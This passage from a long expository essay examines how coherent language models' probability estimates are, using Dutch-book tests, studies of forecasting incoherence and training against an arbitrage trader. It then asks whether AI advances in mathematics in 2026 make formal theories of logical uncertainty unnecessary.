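C is true exactly when A or B is, so its probability should be 0.7833. There are three possible outcomes: A and C are true, B and C are true, or none of them is. Let a, b and c be the numbers of shares a trader buys in each claim, with negative numbers for sales. The program chooses them to make t as large as possible, subject to

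a(1 − 0.4000) + b(0 − 0.3833) + c(1 − 0.8167) ≥ t

a(0 − 0.4000) + b(1 − 0.3833) + c(1 − 0.8167) ≥ t

a(0 − 0.4000) + b(0 − 0.3833) + c(0 − 0.8167) ≥ t

|a| + |b| + |c| ≤ 1

In each of the first three lines, the left side is the trader's profit in one outcome, so t is the worst-case profit. The last line limits the size of the bets, since otherwise a trader could double any sure profit by doubling every bet.

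The best choice is to buy a third of a share in A and in B and sell a third of a share in C. The purchases cost 26.11 cents and the sale brings in 27.22, which leaves a profit of 1.11 cents in every outcome. If C turns out true, the trader owes a third of a dollar on it but collects the same amount on A or B.

No other bets can guarantee a larger profit. Raising the prices of A and B by 1.11 cents each and lowering the price of C by 1.11 cents would make them coherent, and nobody can be sure of a profit at coherent prices. A trader limited to one share in total can gain at most 1.11 cents from the difference between the original and coherent prices. The largest guaranteed profit therefore equals the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, measured by the price that has to move furthest. Statisticians measured incoherence by both guaranteed profit and distance from coherence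 long before they applied the idea to language models, as *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) recounts. In these units, if the probabilities of a claim and its negation total 1.10, the guaranteed profit is 0.05, because the trader has to divide one share between them.

### Forecasts of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 100 combinations of a stock and a date in late 2025. They showed each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns and divided the next day's return into four ranges, which can form 14 events besides the impossible and the certain one. They asked about each event in a separate session, much as different users would. Across all variations, they collected 365,100 forecasts.

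The average guaranteed profit ran from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. The larger figure is as bad as giving a claim and its negation probabilities that total 1.40. Even the smaller figure is about 40 times the most that rounding could produce. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models were usually more accurate.

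The remaining experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B, which had looked unusually coherent in early trials. Adding questions that involved two stocks at once, such as whether both would fall sharply, raised the profit by 0.0024 on average. Adding questions can never lower the largest profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight questions. In some sets, four questions split a fifth, "stock A falls in the lowest range", according to what stock B does, so the four probabilities should have added up to the fifth. Those sets were more incoherent than sets of the same size without such a sum, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 in a similar comparison of two days.

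Irrelevant remarks increased incoherence more, in some cases multiplying the profit by about ten. Incoherence rose when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning, or a phone battery at 70%. The largest increases came from a remark that the person felt optimistic and from an admittedly uninformed guess that the probability was "around 70%". Such a guess may move the probabilities of an event and its complement in the same direction. If a model would otherwise have given 40% and 60% but moved each halfway to 70%, it would give 55% and 65%, which total 120%.

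Random variation explains little of this incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, and averaging the repetitions helped only modestly. But when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one query, the incoherence nearly vanished. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar pattern in questions about politics, economics and entertainment. When they asked related questions in separate chats, they could construct Dutch books in more than half of their scenarios for almost every model and law they tested. Within a single dialogue, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. These models can evidently apply the laws when the related claims appear in the same conversation. But unlike a logical inductor, which keeps one list of prices for everyone, a language model produces a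 new answer in each conversation.

None of these are mathematical claims. Anyone can see how the ranges of a stock's return are related, but in mathematics it may take years to discover that one claim implies another. A Dutch-book test can use only the relations that the tester knows. Hacking's point from 1967 also applies, since a model that misjudges two conjectures linked by a long proof may not have found the proof, but a missing proof can't explain why a model's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 120%.

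The method can be used on claims with no known answer. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead and found average profits of 0.007 to 0.008 without waiting for those days to arrive.

### How the results vary by law and by model

The strongest models come close to coherence in some tests. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven models follow the law of total probability. Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to a news source being careful, and gives a report a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it isn't. It should then give the report a 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% chance of being true. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, after showing the model records such as the source's past reports. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the answers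 implied by their other probabilities by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when he reworded the questions.

In all seven models, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors. Part of this link is unavoidable, since two different answers to the same question can't both be right. The link still makes incoherence a useful warning about claims that nobody can check. Models that reasoned at greater length were not reliably more coherent. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent ones used between 4,400 and 7,200.

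How one reads a probability from a model also affects the result. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Both models judged which of three labels fitted a text, for example whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The probabilities of a label and its negation should total 1. Jev's totals were off by 0.064 on average. Qwen's were off by 0.122 when it wrote its probabilities out, and by 0.293 when Li and colleagues took them from the first token of its answer. With the second method, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Jev did worse with three options than with two. Its probabilities for the three labels totalled 1.14 on average, when they should have totalled 1 because exactly one label had to apply.

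A language model can obey one law of probability while breaking another. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that five models rarely rated "A and B" as more probable than A alone, doing so in 0 to 10% of cases. But when the evidence for a claim grew steadily stronger, their probabilities failed to rise steadily in 27 to 47% of cases. A model may also do well on a question only because it is familiar. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev on a famous psychology problem, in which people tend to judge that someone is more likely to have a certain job and be an activist than to have the job at all. Jev answered the original problem correctly all 500 times but an edited version incorrectly all 500 times, probably because it had learned the answer to the original.

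Good calibration doesn't ensure coherence. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared a model's confidence on two-step questions with its confidence on the second step alone, given the answer to the first. The second step can't be harder than the whole question, so confidence in it shouldn't be lower, but it was 31% of the time. They measured confidence by agreement among 16 sampled answers, which can vary by 12 percentage points by chance alone, so some of these reversals may be noise. When the same model stated its confidence as a number, it violated the rule only 4.9% of the time. But the numbers it gave were nearly always close to 100%, and a model that gives 100% to everything can't violate the rule.

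Coherence also constrains how probabilities change over time. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) describes a Dutch book against a forecaster whose probability today differs from the average probability it expects to give after new evidence. If the largest such difference is D, a trader is guaranteed to win D/(1 + D) of the forecaster's money, or a fifth of it when D is 0.25. Logical inductors avoid such differences in the limit, and ARC wants its heuristic estimators to avoid them exactly.

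### A perfect predictor with two prices for one claim

Dragonevskiy (2026) offered an explanation for part of this incoherence in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proving that a model can become incoherent by predicting its training text perfectly.

In a simple example, two authors write 500 texts each. The first always asserts a certain claim and the second always denies it. The first wrote 350 texts in a formal style and 150 in a casual one, and the second did the reverse. The correlation between style and author is 0.4, the difference between 70% and 30%. Since 350 of the 500 formal texts assert the claim, a perfect predictor gives it a probability of 0.7 when the question is formal and 0.3 when it is casual. A trader can sell a share at 0.7 in the formal style and buy one at 0.3 in the casual style. Both shares are in the same claim, so the payouts cancel and the trader keeps 0.4 whether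 the claim is true or false. In general, a correlation of ρ leads to prices of (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2 and a sure profit of ρ.

The model is coherent within each style, since it gives the negation 0.3 in the formal style and 0.7 in the casual one. It is also perfectly calibrated about what the texts assert, so the theorem doesn't conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' argument that prediction encourages calibration. But the training penalty is computed separately for each text, without any comparison of the probabilities across styles. A larger model or more text of the same kind would only bring those probabilities closer to 0.7 and 0.3. In a logical inductor's market, traders would close any lasting gap between the prices of provably equivalent sentences.

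One can object that the model has made no mistake, since style is evidence about who wrote a text and a good reasoner uses evidence. Dragonevskiy agreed that this is true of the training texts, but replied that a user chooses the style or language of a question freely, so the choice is no evidence about the claim. Whether someone asks about twin primes in English or Russian has no bearing on the primes. He meant that training rewards imitation of the texts, while users want an answer that doesn't depend on how they ask.

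The reply is convincing when the change is a translation or a switch from "yes or no" to "true or false". Other changes of wording are harder to judge, because a technical phrasing may suggest a more careful version of the claim. Dragonevskiy applied his rule only to wordings that the developer has declared equivalent, so someone must still decide which wordings are equivalent. The theorem also concerns training by prediction alone, and later training could narrow the gap.

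### Why nobody can check full coherence

The obvious remedy, training a model against a trader that looks for Dutch books, would be incomplete because no practical trader could find all of them. The linear program used to find them needs a line for every possible outcome. Three claims about one stock required three lines, but 50 unrelated yes-or-no claims would require 2^50, or about a million billion.

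Nobody knows a fast way to check every set of probabilities for coherence. Suppose a model gives a long logical formula a probability of 1. That probability is coherent exactly when some choice of true and false for the formula's variables makes the formula true, so a fast test for coherence would quickly settle whether such a choice exists for any given formula. If n probabilities are coherent, some weighting of at most n + 1 outcomes proves it, and a computer can check that proof quickly. Computer scientists call problems with both these features NP-complete. They know of no polynomial-time method for any of them, though they haven't proved that none exists.

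Dragonevskiy concluded that any bounded reasoner can be coherent only up to some level. At level k, a trader may combine up to k claims in a bet, provided a simple rule of logic connects them. For any fixed k, a program can check all such bets in polynomial time. Level two covers a claim and its negation, or one claim in two wordings. Level three includes bets that combine the claims A, B, and "A and B".

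A model's probabilities can be consistent when checked two at a time but inconsistent when checked three at a time. For example, given three claims A, B and C, any two of the statements "exactly one of A and B is true", "exactly one of B and C is true" and "exactly one of A and C is true" can be true together, but all three can't. If a model gives each statement 90%, a trader who can combine only two of them can't guarantee a profit. A trader who can combine all three can sell one share of each, where a share pays $1 if its statement is true, and collect $2.70 while owing at most $2.

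Dragonevskiy acknowledged that logical induction had anticipated this use of bounded traders, and Andrews noted the same connection. Garrabrant and colleagues limited the traders' running time, whereas Dragonevskiy limited the number of claims per bet and required the profit to be certain immediately. His restrictions make it possible to measure how far a model falls short today, which the logical induction criterion doesn't allow. However, his traders can profit only from violations of logical relations, not from a model's failure to learn a frequency.

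### Training against a trader

Rewarding models for accurate forecasts doesn't reliably make them coherent. Earlier work had given reason to hope it might. According to Andrews, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) showed that consistency among a model's forecasts predicted their accuracy. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model on the outcomes of its forecasts reduced a measure of its inconsistency by 15% overall. Its errors on claims joined by "and" fell by 75%, but its errors on negations rose by 46%.

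Dragonevskiy added the trader's profit directly to the training penalty. Before doing so, he measured four small models and committed to dropping the project if the median profit was below 0.05 in all of them. The highest median was 0.024. He accepted that the project had failed this test but continued because some cases still showed large profits. When he put the same claim to a model as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English, the average profit was 0.15 for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.02 with 3 billion and 0.06 with 7 billion. These figures are half the gap between the model's two probabilities, so the smallest model's answers differed by about 30 percentage points on average. His theorem predicts this kind of incoherence, but he noticed the pattern only after seeing the data, so he didn't count it as a test of the theorem.

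He then trained the smallest model on facts and penalized it by the profit of the best trader at level two. On claims it had not seen in training, the median profit from negations was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a model trained on the facts alone. But two of the four runs collapsed. Some of the collapsed models gave every claim 50%, and others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth. A trader could not profit from either kind.

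To fix this, Dragonevskiy added another penalty, the model's Brier score on claims with known answers. He also weakened the trader's penalty and kept the best version from each run. Eight of ten runs met his standard for stability, and the models were right on 85% of new facts, compared with 83% without the trader. He later trained models with the new penalty but no trader to separate their effects.

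| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Profit from negations (median) | Profit across two formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and known-answer penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, known-answer penalty and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The known-answer penalty accounts for some of the improvement on negations, but only the trader reduced the differences between formats. In another experiment, a small network replaced the trader and was not told which bets were sound. It learned to put about 75% of its money on real opportunities instead of decoys, up from about half.

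The method worked less reliably on the 7-billion-parameter model. The profit from negations fell to zero and the profit across formats halved, but one run in four collapsed. No runs collapsed in a small trial with different settings.

Dragonevskiy also found that one reason for the 7-billion-parameter model's low incoherence before this training was that it was almost completely certain of nearly every answer. A model that gives a claim 100% and its negation 0% can't lose to a level-two trader betting on that pair, even if the claim is false. The model was still far from coherent where it lacked knowledge. When the questions were which of two mountains is higher or which of two rivers is longer, the median profit from betting against it was above 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a pair. SmolLM3, a model from a different family, was more confident about real facts than about invented ones,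 so the Qwen models' false certainty may come from how developers trained them.

Dragonevskiy pointed out that the trader couldn't exploit a coherent believer in a flat earth, and that a model learns what is true only from the claims with known answers. He trained on simple facts and comparisons, for which answers are easy to get. For an open conjecture, the same training could make a model's probability consistent with its probabilities for related claims, but all of them could still be far too high.

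## The argument that learned confidence makes the theory unnecessary

MIRI wanted a theory of logical uncertainty so that machines could reason well about claims nobody had settled. Language models now do this well, and no AI company has reported using logical induction, or any other formal theory of logical uncertainty, to build them. The theory therefore looks unnecessary, and the question behind it moot.

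People usually hold only parts of this argument. Dewey gave an early version in 2017, forecasting that learning from people would leave a formal theory little to add. The blogger djbinder supplied the premise about current models in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), writing that AI systems had become "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems". A critic on LessWrong argued that researchers in agent foundations, the field that logical induction belongs to, had repeatedly failed to connect their idealized models to real systems, and doubted that the models were relevant.

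"Unnecessary" can mean three things here: that nobody needs the theory to build capable systems, to judge how far to trust their confidence, or to explain where that confidence comes from. The mathematics of 2026 is strong evidence for the first claim but much weaker evidence for the other two.

### Building capable systems

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. He had worked with the company's models to produce the proof, which was 17 million lines of Lean. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the theorem was exactly the library's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and that several independent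 programs had checked every step. Two of those programs come with a proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

It was one of many such successes. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. The earlier record for one year was four. Many of the results came from a single OpenAI release on 6 October, which covered 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the models were mostly finding proofs.

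A system that finds long proofs has to handle logical uncertainty throughout. Before it has proved an intermediate claim, it must estimate whether the claim is likely to be true and worth the effort of proving. If its estimates were usually bad, it would spend all its time on dead ends. Language models that find long proofs evidently make useful estimates about unproved claims, and they learned to do so in training. The argument is therefore right that the theory is unnecessary for building capable systems.

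MIRI had not committed itself strongly to the opposite view. Soares said in 2016 that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms and that the theory was meant to help people design systems whose reasoning they could understand. People can benefit from a computer-checked proof without understanding the model's guesses.

For the same reason, success at proving theorems is weak evidence that a model's confidence is accurate. Suppose a model assigns a 90% chance of success to each of ten ideas for a proof, and one of them works. Its Brier score is 0.73, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by assigning 50% every time, but it still proves the theorem because Lean rejects the nine failures. ChatGPT was similarly overconfident about 100 open conjectures. Its forecasts implied that it would solve about 54, and it solved nine.

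### Whether faster proof removes the uncertainty

At the pace djbinder measured, machines would solve the other 68 problems on the list in about 13 months. If they can settle conjectures that quickly, people may have little need to estimate how likely a conjecture is to be true while they wait for the answer.

The remaining problems are probably harder, though. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results left more than 3,600 unsolved. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that none of the results brought anyone closer to settling P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

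A faster reasoner still has open questions. A computer that becomes a thousand times faster can work out digits of π that were previously out of reach, but there are always digits further along. Some proofs will likewise always be out of reach, and no program can tell in general whether a claim has a proof at all. Attempting more problems also raises more questions. For example, each intermediate claim in a 17-million-line proof was an open question until the system proved it.

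Machines may not soon be able to settle some of the claims that people rely on in practice. Online banking, for example, relies on the assumption that nobody can quickly break certain codes. Finding one fast method would refute this assumption, but proving it requires ruling out every possible method, which for the usual codes would also prove that P and NP differ. A great increase in mathematical ability may therefore lead to broken codes long before it leads to proofs of security.

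In November 2026 there were rumours that AI companies had broken RSA, a widely used code. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that he had no specific information about a dangerous break, but he thought it would take "astonishing good luck" for all current codes to survive the new AI mathematicians. That is a probability judgement about unproved mathematical claims. A lot of money depends on those claims, and faster proof had made the judgement more urgent.

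Experts also disagree about which questions machines will settle. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow wrote on 3 December that he firmly believes P and NP differ and expects no proof in his lifetime, by person or machine. A proof would have to show, among much else, that no neural network, whatever its weights, could efficiently solve certain problems. A reader named Patrick replied that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months, and that he couldn't see what justified Fortnow's confidence. He added that someone a few hundred years ago might have called Kepler's conjecture about stacking spheres unprovable because a proof would have to rule out every arrangement, but mathematicians eventually proved it.

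Recent experience supports Patrick's caution. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recounts that on the evening before the proof came out, someone at dinner asked him whether AI was still several years away from proving the hypothesis.

### A false assumption that many results relied on

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is a good test of what confidence in an unproved claim is worth. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle about true-or-false variables. Each clause lists three variables with a required value for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them has its required value. The task is to determine whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. With 50 variables there are about a million billion choices. The fastest method in Seto's table in *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* takes about 1.307ⁿ steps for n variables, or roughly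 650,000 for 50.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999. It states that, for some constant c above 0, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps. If so, researchers might lower the 1.307 but could never bring it arbitrarily close to 1. The history seemed to support the hypothesis. Among methods that use no randomness, the base fell from 1.839 in 1979 to 1.334 in 2010, then only to 1.328 by 2018.

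In October 2026 OpenAI's AI found a method whose number of steps is, apart from minor factors, at most

2^(C · n · log log n / √log n)

for some constant C. As n grows, the fraction log log n / √log n shrinks to zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c above 0, and ETH is false. Anthropic released a refutation too. Within a month, as Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, there was a simpler one.

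ETH is an asymptotic claim, and its refutation may make no difference to any puzzle that people will ever solve. If C is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the new method's exponent for a million variables is about 0.97n, while the older method's is 0.39n. Under those assumptions, the new method would be faster only for puzzles with far more variables than the observable universe has atoms. The published formula doesn't give C, so the true crossover could come earlier. Someone who used ETH only to predict that large 3-SAT puzzles would stay hard might not need to change that prediction yet.

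Theorists used it for much more than that. Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists some results that depended on ETH. One concerns finding k people in a network of n who are all friends with each other. Checking every group of k people takes about n^k steps, and if ETH were true, no method could make the exponent grow more slowly than in proportion to k. The failure of ETH removes an argument for such conclusions but, as Fortnow pointed out, does not make them false.

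How much confidence such a conclusion should lose depends on how probable it was if ETH was false. Suppose a theorist had given ETH a probability of 70%, and thought the claim about groups of friends had a 50% chance of being true if ETH was false. Since ETH implies the claim, its probability was 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85%. A colleague who agreed about ETH but put the second figure at 10% would have had 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 73%. The two hardly disagreed before October 2026. After the refutation, each one's confidence should have fallen to the second figure, which was 50% for the theorist and 10% for the colleague. That figure had mattered little before, and few people had any reason to write it down.

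### What confidence was warranted beforehand

The 70% comes from the complexity theorist Ryan Williams, who published his personal estimates for several open questions in 2019. Seto's article reproduces them. Williams gave 25% to the strong version of ETH (SETH), which says roughly that trying every choice is close to the best possible method when clauses can be long. SETH implies ETH, so when ETH failed, SETH failed too. In an earlier talk, *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, Williams had said that he thought SETH was false and that this was a minority view. Seto agreed with him but admitted that he had no real grounds for it.

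Fortnow was more cautious about SETH than the majority Williams described. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), he wrote that one couldn't be completely confident in SETH or in another assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove either soon. Ten years later, OpenAI's AI had refuted SETH and proved the Unique Games Conjecture.

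Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, thought researchers could go too far in refusing to estimate anything without a proof, because those who discard all other evidence will learn more slowly. He tended to agree with Aaronson's remark that in other sciences P ≠ NP would by now count as a law of nature. Estimates also affect what people work on. Williams said that believing the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis to be false had led him to many ideas he would never have found otherwise.

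If estimates are worth making, there should be some way to tell a good one from a bad one before anyone finds a proof. The essay *What's the probability of the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2017) describes one standard, under which people judge subjective probabilities only by whether they are consistent with each other. Williams's estimates of 25% for SETH, 70% for ETH and 80% for P ≠ NP meet this standard, because each hypothesis implies the next and so can't be more probable than it. But 97%, 98% and 99% would also have met it, so consistency alone doesn't show which estimates are better.

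A track record is more informative. Williams also gave a 5% chance to the claim that randomness lets programs with very little memory solve more problems, and OpenAI's October results include a proof that it doesn't. His Brier score on these three claims averages 0.185, better than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50% each time. But three claims are far too few to judge him by, and a single algorithm settled two of them. One event can't show whether 70% was too high. Similarly, the new proof doesn't show how strongly Bernhard Riemann was entitled to believe his hypothesis when he called it "very probable" in 1859.

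Using the record of the whole field doesn't solve the problem, because the answer depends on which claims one counts. In Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018), Fortnow called Williams's 20% chance that P = NP "nearly 20% too high" and argued that people who cited past surprises were ignoring the vast majority of theorems that had turned out as expected. The results of 2026 give both sides more examples. One that turned out as theorists expected was a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson explained in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that theorists had seen the conjecture since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP.

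Some researchers were confident but wrong about how fast matrices can be multiplied. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n^ω steps, and researchers wanted to know how small ω could be. The best known bound fell only from 2.376 in 1990 to 2.3712 in August 2026. OpenAI then lowered it to 2.25 and proved that it can go no lower. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalled colleagues who had been extremely confident that ω was 2. He had doubted them but had no strong argument for a higher value.

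Theorists often rely on rules of thumb in such cases, such as the preference for "pretty" numbers described in Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026). From 1976 to 2020, the best fast method for a version of the travelling-salesman problem guaranteed a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, and some people thought 1.5 was optimal. Three researchers then lowered that factor by 1/10^36. Nobody believes the new figure is the true limit, and one of the three thinks the limit is 4/3. This rule would not have helped with ω, since 2 and 9/4 are both pretty. The decades of tiny improvements in 3-SAT and matrix multiplication were also a poor guide to the limit, because they reflected how hard the next step was for people.

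Logical induction doesn't provide the missing standard either. Because ETH is refutable, its price in every logical inductor approaches zero. But the criterion doesn't constrain the price on any particular day, so a logical inductor could have priced ETH at 70 cents in 2019, or at 5 or 99. A heuristic estimator would have to base its estimate on the arguments available in 2019, which is closer to what we want, but nobody has built a general one.

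Another possible standard is the judgement of the best reasoner with the same limits. *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique*, an essay on Boaz Barak's website, considers the probability that point 17 in a graph of n points belongs to the graph's largest fully connected group, which has n^0.49 members. The graph determines the answer, but if n is 10,000, the group has about 91 members, so someone who can't find it might reasonably start from 0.9%. The essay expresses the hope that for some problems one algorithm does better than any other in the time available. The algorithm's intermediate state would then describe what every observer with similar resources knows about the answer.

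This would make "warranted confidence" a fact about a problem and a computing budget. It also explains how a reasoner limited to the human effort spent by 2019 might have been right to give ETH 70%, while one with the computing power of 2026 should have given it nearly 0%. But nobody knows the best algorithm for judging conjectures, or whether there is one, so we can't yet use this standard to judge whether Williams's 70% was right.

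Testing is enough to judge a model's confidence on questions whose answers regularly become known, and it requires no theory of logical uncertainty. But it isn't enough to judge confidence in a single claim, such as ETH in 2019. A standard for such claims would still be useful, but logical induction did not provide one.

### Explaining learned confidence

In the LessWrong discussion *Suppose someone offered you a bet on P = NP*, one participant argued that what people call mathematical intuition results from computations in mathematicians' brains. The participant wrote that it would be good to know what the algorithms are or should be, but "we don't have them ...". We can also ask which algorithms a language model uses or should use. Logical induction is at least an idealized form of such an algorithm, so it might explain what a model learns in training.

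Some researchers in agent foundations have suggested that language models may approximate an ideal form of induction. A model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. Given "2, 4, 8, 16", for example, it will continue with 32. One researcher usually thinks of this ability as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, though he said one might expect something more like logical induction, and guessed that the truth lay in between. If he is right, engineers unknowingly built something the theory describes. Another researcher doubted that models approximate either ideal. He pictured a model as a mixture of many small circuits, weighted by how well they had fitted the training data, and thought it hard to say what kind of induction the circuits with the most weight do.

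Part of this is testable. The critic who complained that agent foundations makes no contact with real systems had asked for predictions about them, and received one in reply. A researcher had predicted that language models, without special training, would be reasonably good at continuing the output of randomly chosen programs, the kind of sequence Solomonoff's theory is about, and apparently they are.

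This answers the complaint for Solomonoff's theory more than for logical induction. In that experiment, the model is uncertain because it doesn't know which program produced the sequence. A logically uncertain reasoner may know exactly which program produced it but be unable to run the program long enough. A relevant test would give models programs that are too slow to run and check whether the models' probabilities come to match the frequencies of the outputs.

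Even then, it is unclear what result would count against logical induction. The criterion permits any prices over a finite period, so no finite set of answers can contradict it. Language models give incompatible probabilities for related claims in separate conversations, and the models that reason longest are not reliably the most coherent. This doesn't look much like a logical inductor, but it is compatible with the criterion. The critic's complaint is fair to the extent that someone would have to add an assumption about how quickly a model's faults should shrink to get a prediction from the theory.

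The best existing explanation of learned calibration, by Nakkiran and colleagues, does not use logical induction, so nobody has shown that the theory is needed to explain learned confidence. Nobody has yet explained, with or without the theory, why a model's guesses about hard mathematics are as good as they are.

### What training leaves unaddressed

Some claims will never have a proof or a refutation. The consistency of Peano arithmetic can't be settled within Peano arithmetic, and the security of a code may never be settled in practice. Training with checked answers can't reward a model for a good probability on such a claim, because there is never an answer to check it against. A model can be trained to be coherent, but coherent probabilities may still be badly wrong. In the limit, logical induction gives an undecidable sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1 that is coherent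 with the probabilities of related sentences. The logical induction criterion does not determine whether that probability should be near 0.01 or 0.99.

People who deploy an AI system need assurance about that particular system, with its actual weights and computing time. Testing supports conclusions only about questions like those tested, and corrections fitted to one set of problems have sometimes worsened a model's calibration on another. Logical induction has no advantage over testing here, because it provides no such assurance: its theorems allow absurd probabilities on the day someone consults it.

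A reasoner working on a long problem also has to decide how far to trust the conclusions it will reach later. Its probability today should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later, but ordinary training doesn't compare the two. A logical inductor has this kind of self-trust, though only in the limit, and nobody has shown that anything similar holds for a trained model.

In mathematics, a reasoner can rely on a proof checker instead of trusting itself. Alpöge did not have to decide how far to trust a model's conclusions after months of reasoning, because other programs could verify them. Most long reasoning can't be checked this way. If a model spends weeks assessing which line of research to pursue or how risky a plan is, someone has to decide how far to trust its final confidence, and the model has to decide how far to trust its own notes along the way.

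Finally, people sometimes need to reason from assumptions that are logically false, as everyone who used ETH between 1999 and 2026 did. Logically, a false mathematical assumption implies everything, including that 3-SAT is easy. Theorists nevertheless drew only sensible conclusions from ETH, and much of what they learned remains useful. Before the refutation, Seto predicted that the techniques in papers assuming SETH would survive its failure. Models trained on such papers can presumably reason from ETH in the same way, but we would still lack an account of which conclusions are legitimate.

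Logical induction supplies only part of what is missing here. While a claim is open, a logical inductor may assign reasonable probabilities to what would follow from it, but there is no guarantee that these stay reasonable once the deductive process refutes the claim. This matters for more than discarded conjectures, because a program that compares its options also has to reason about actions that its own code rules out.
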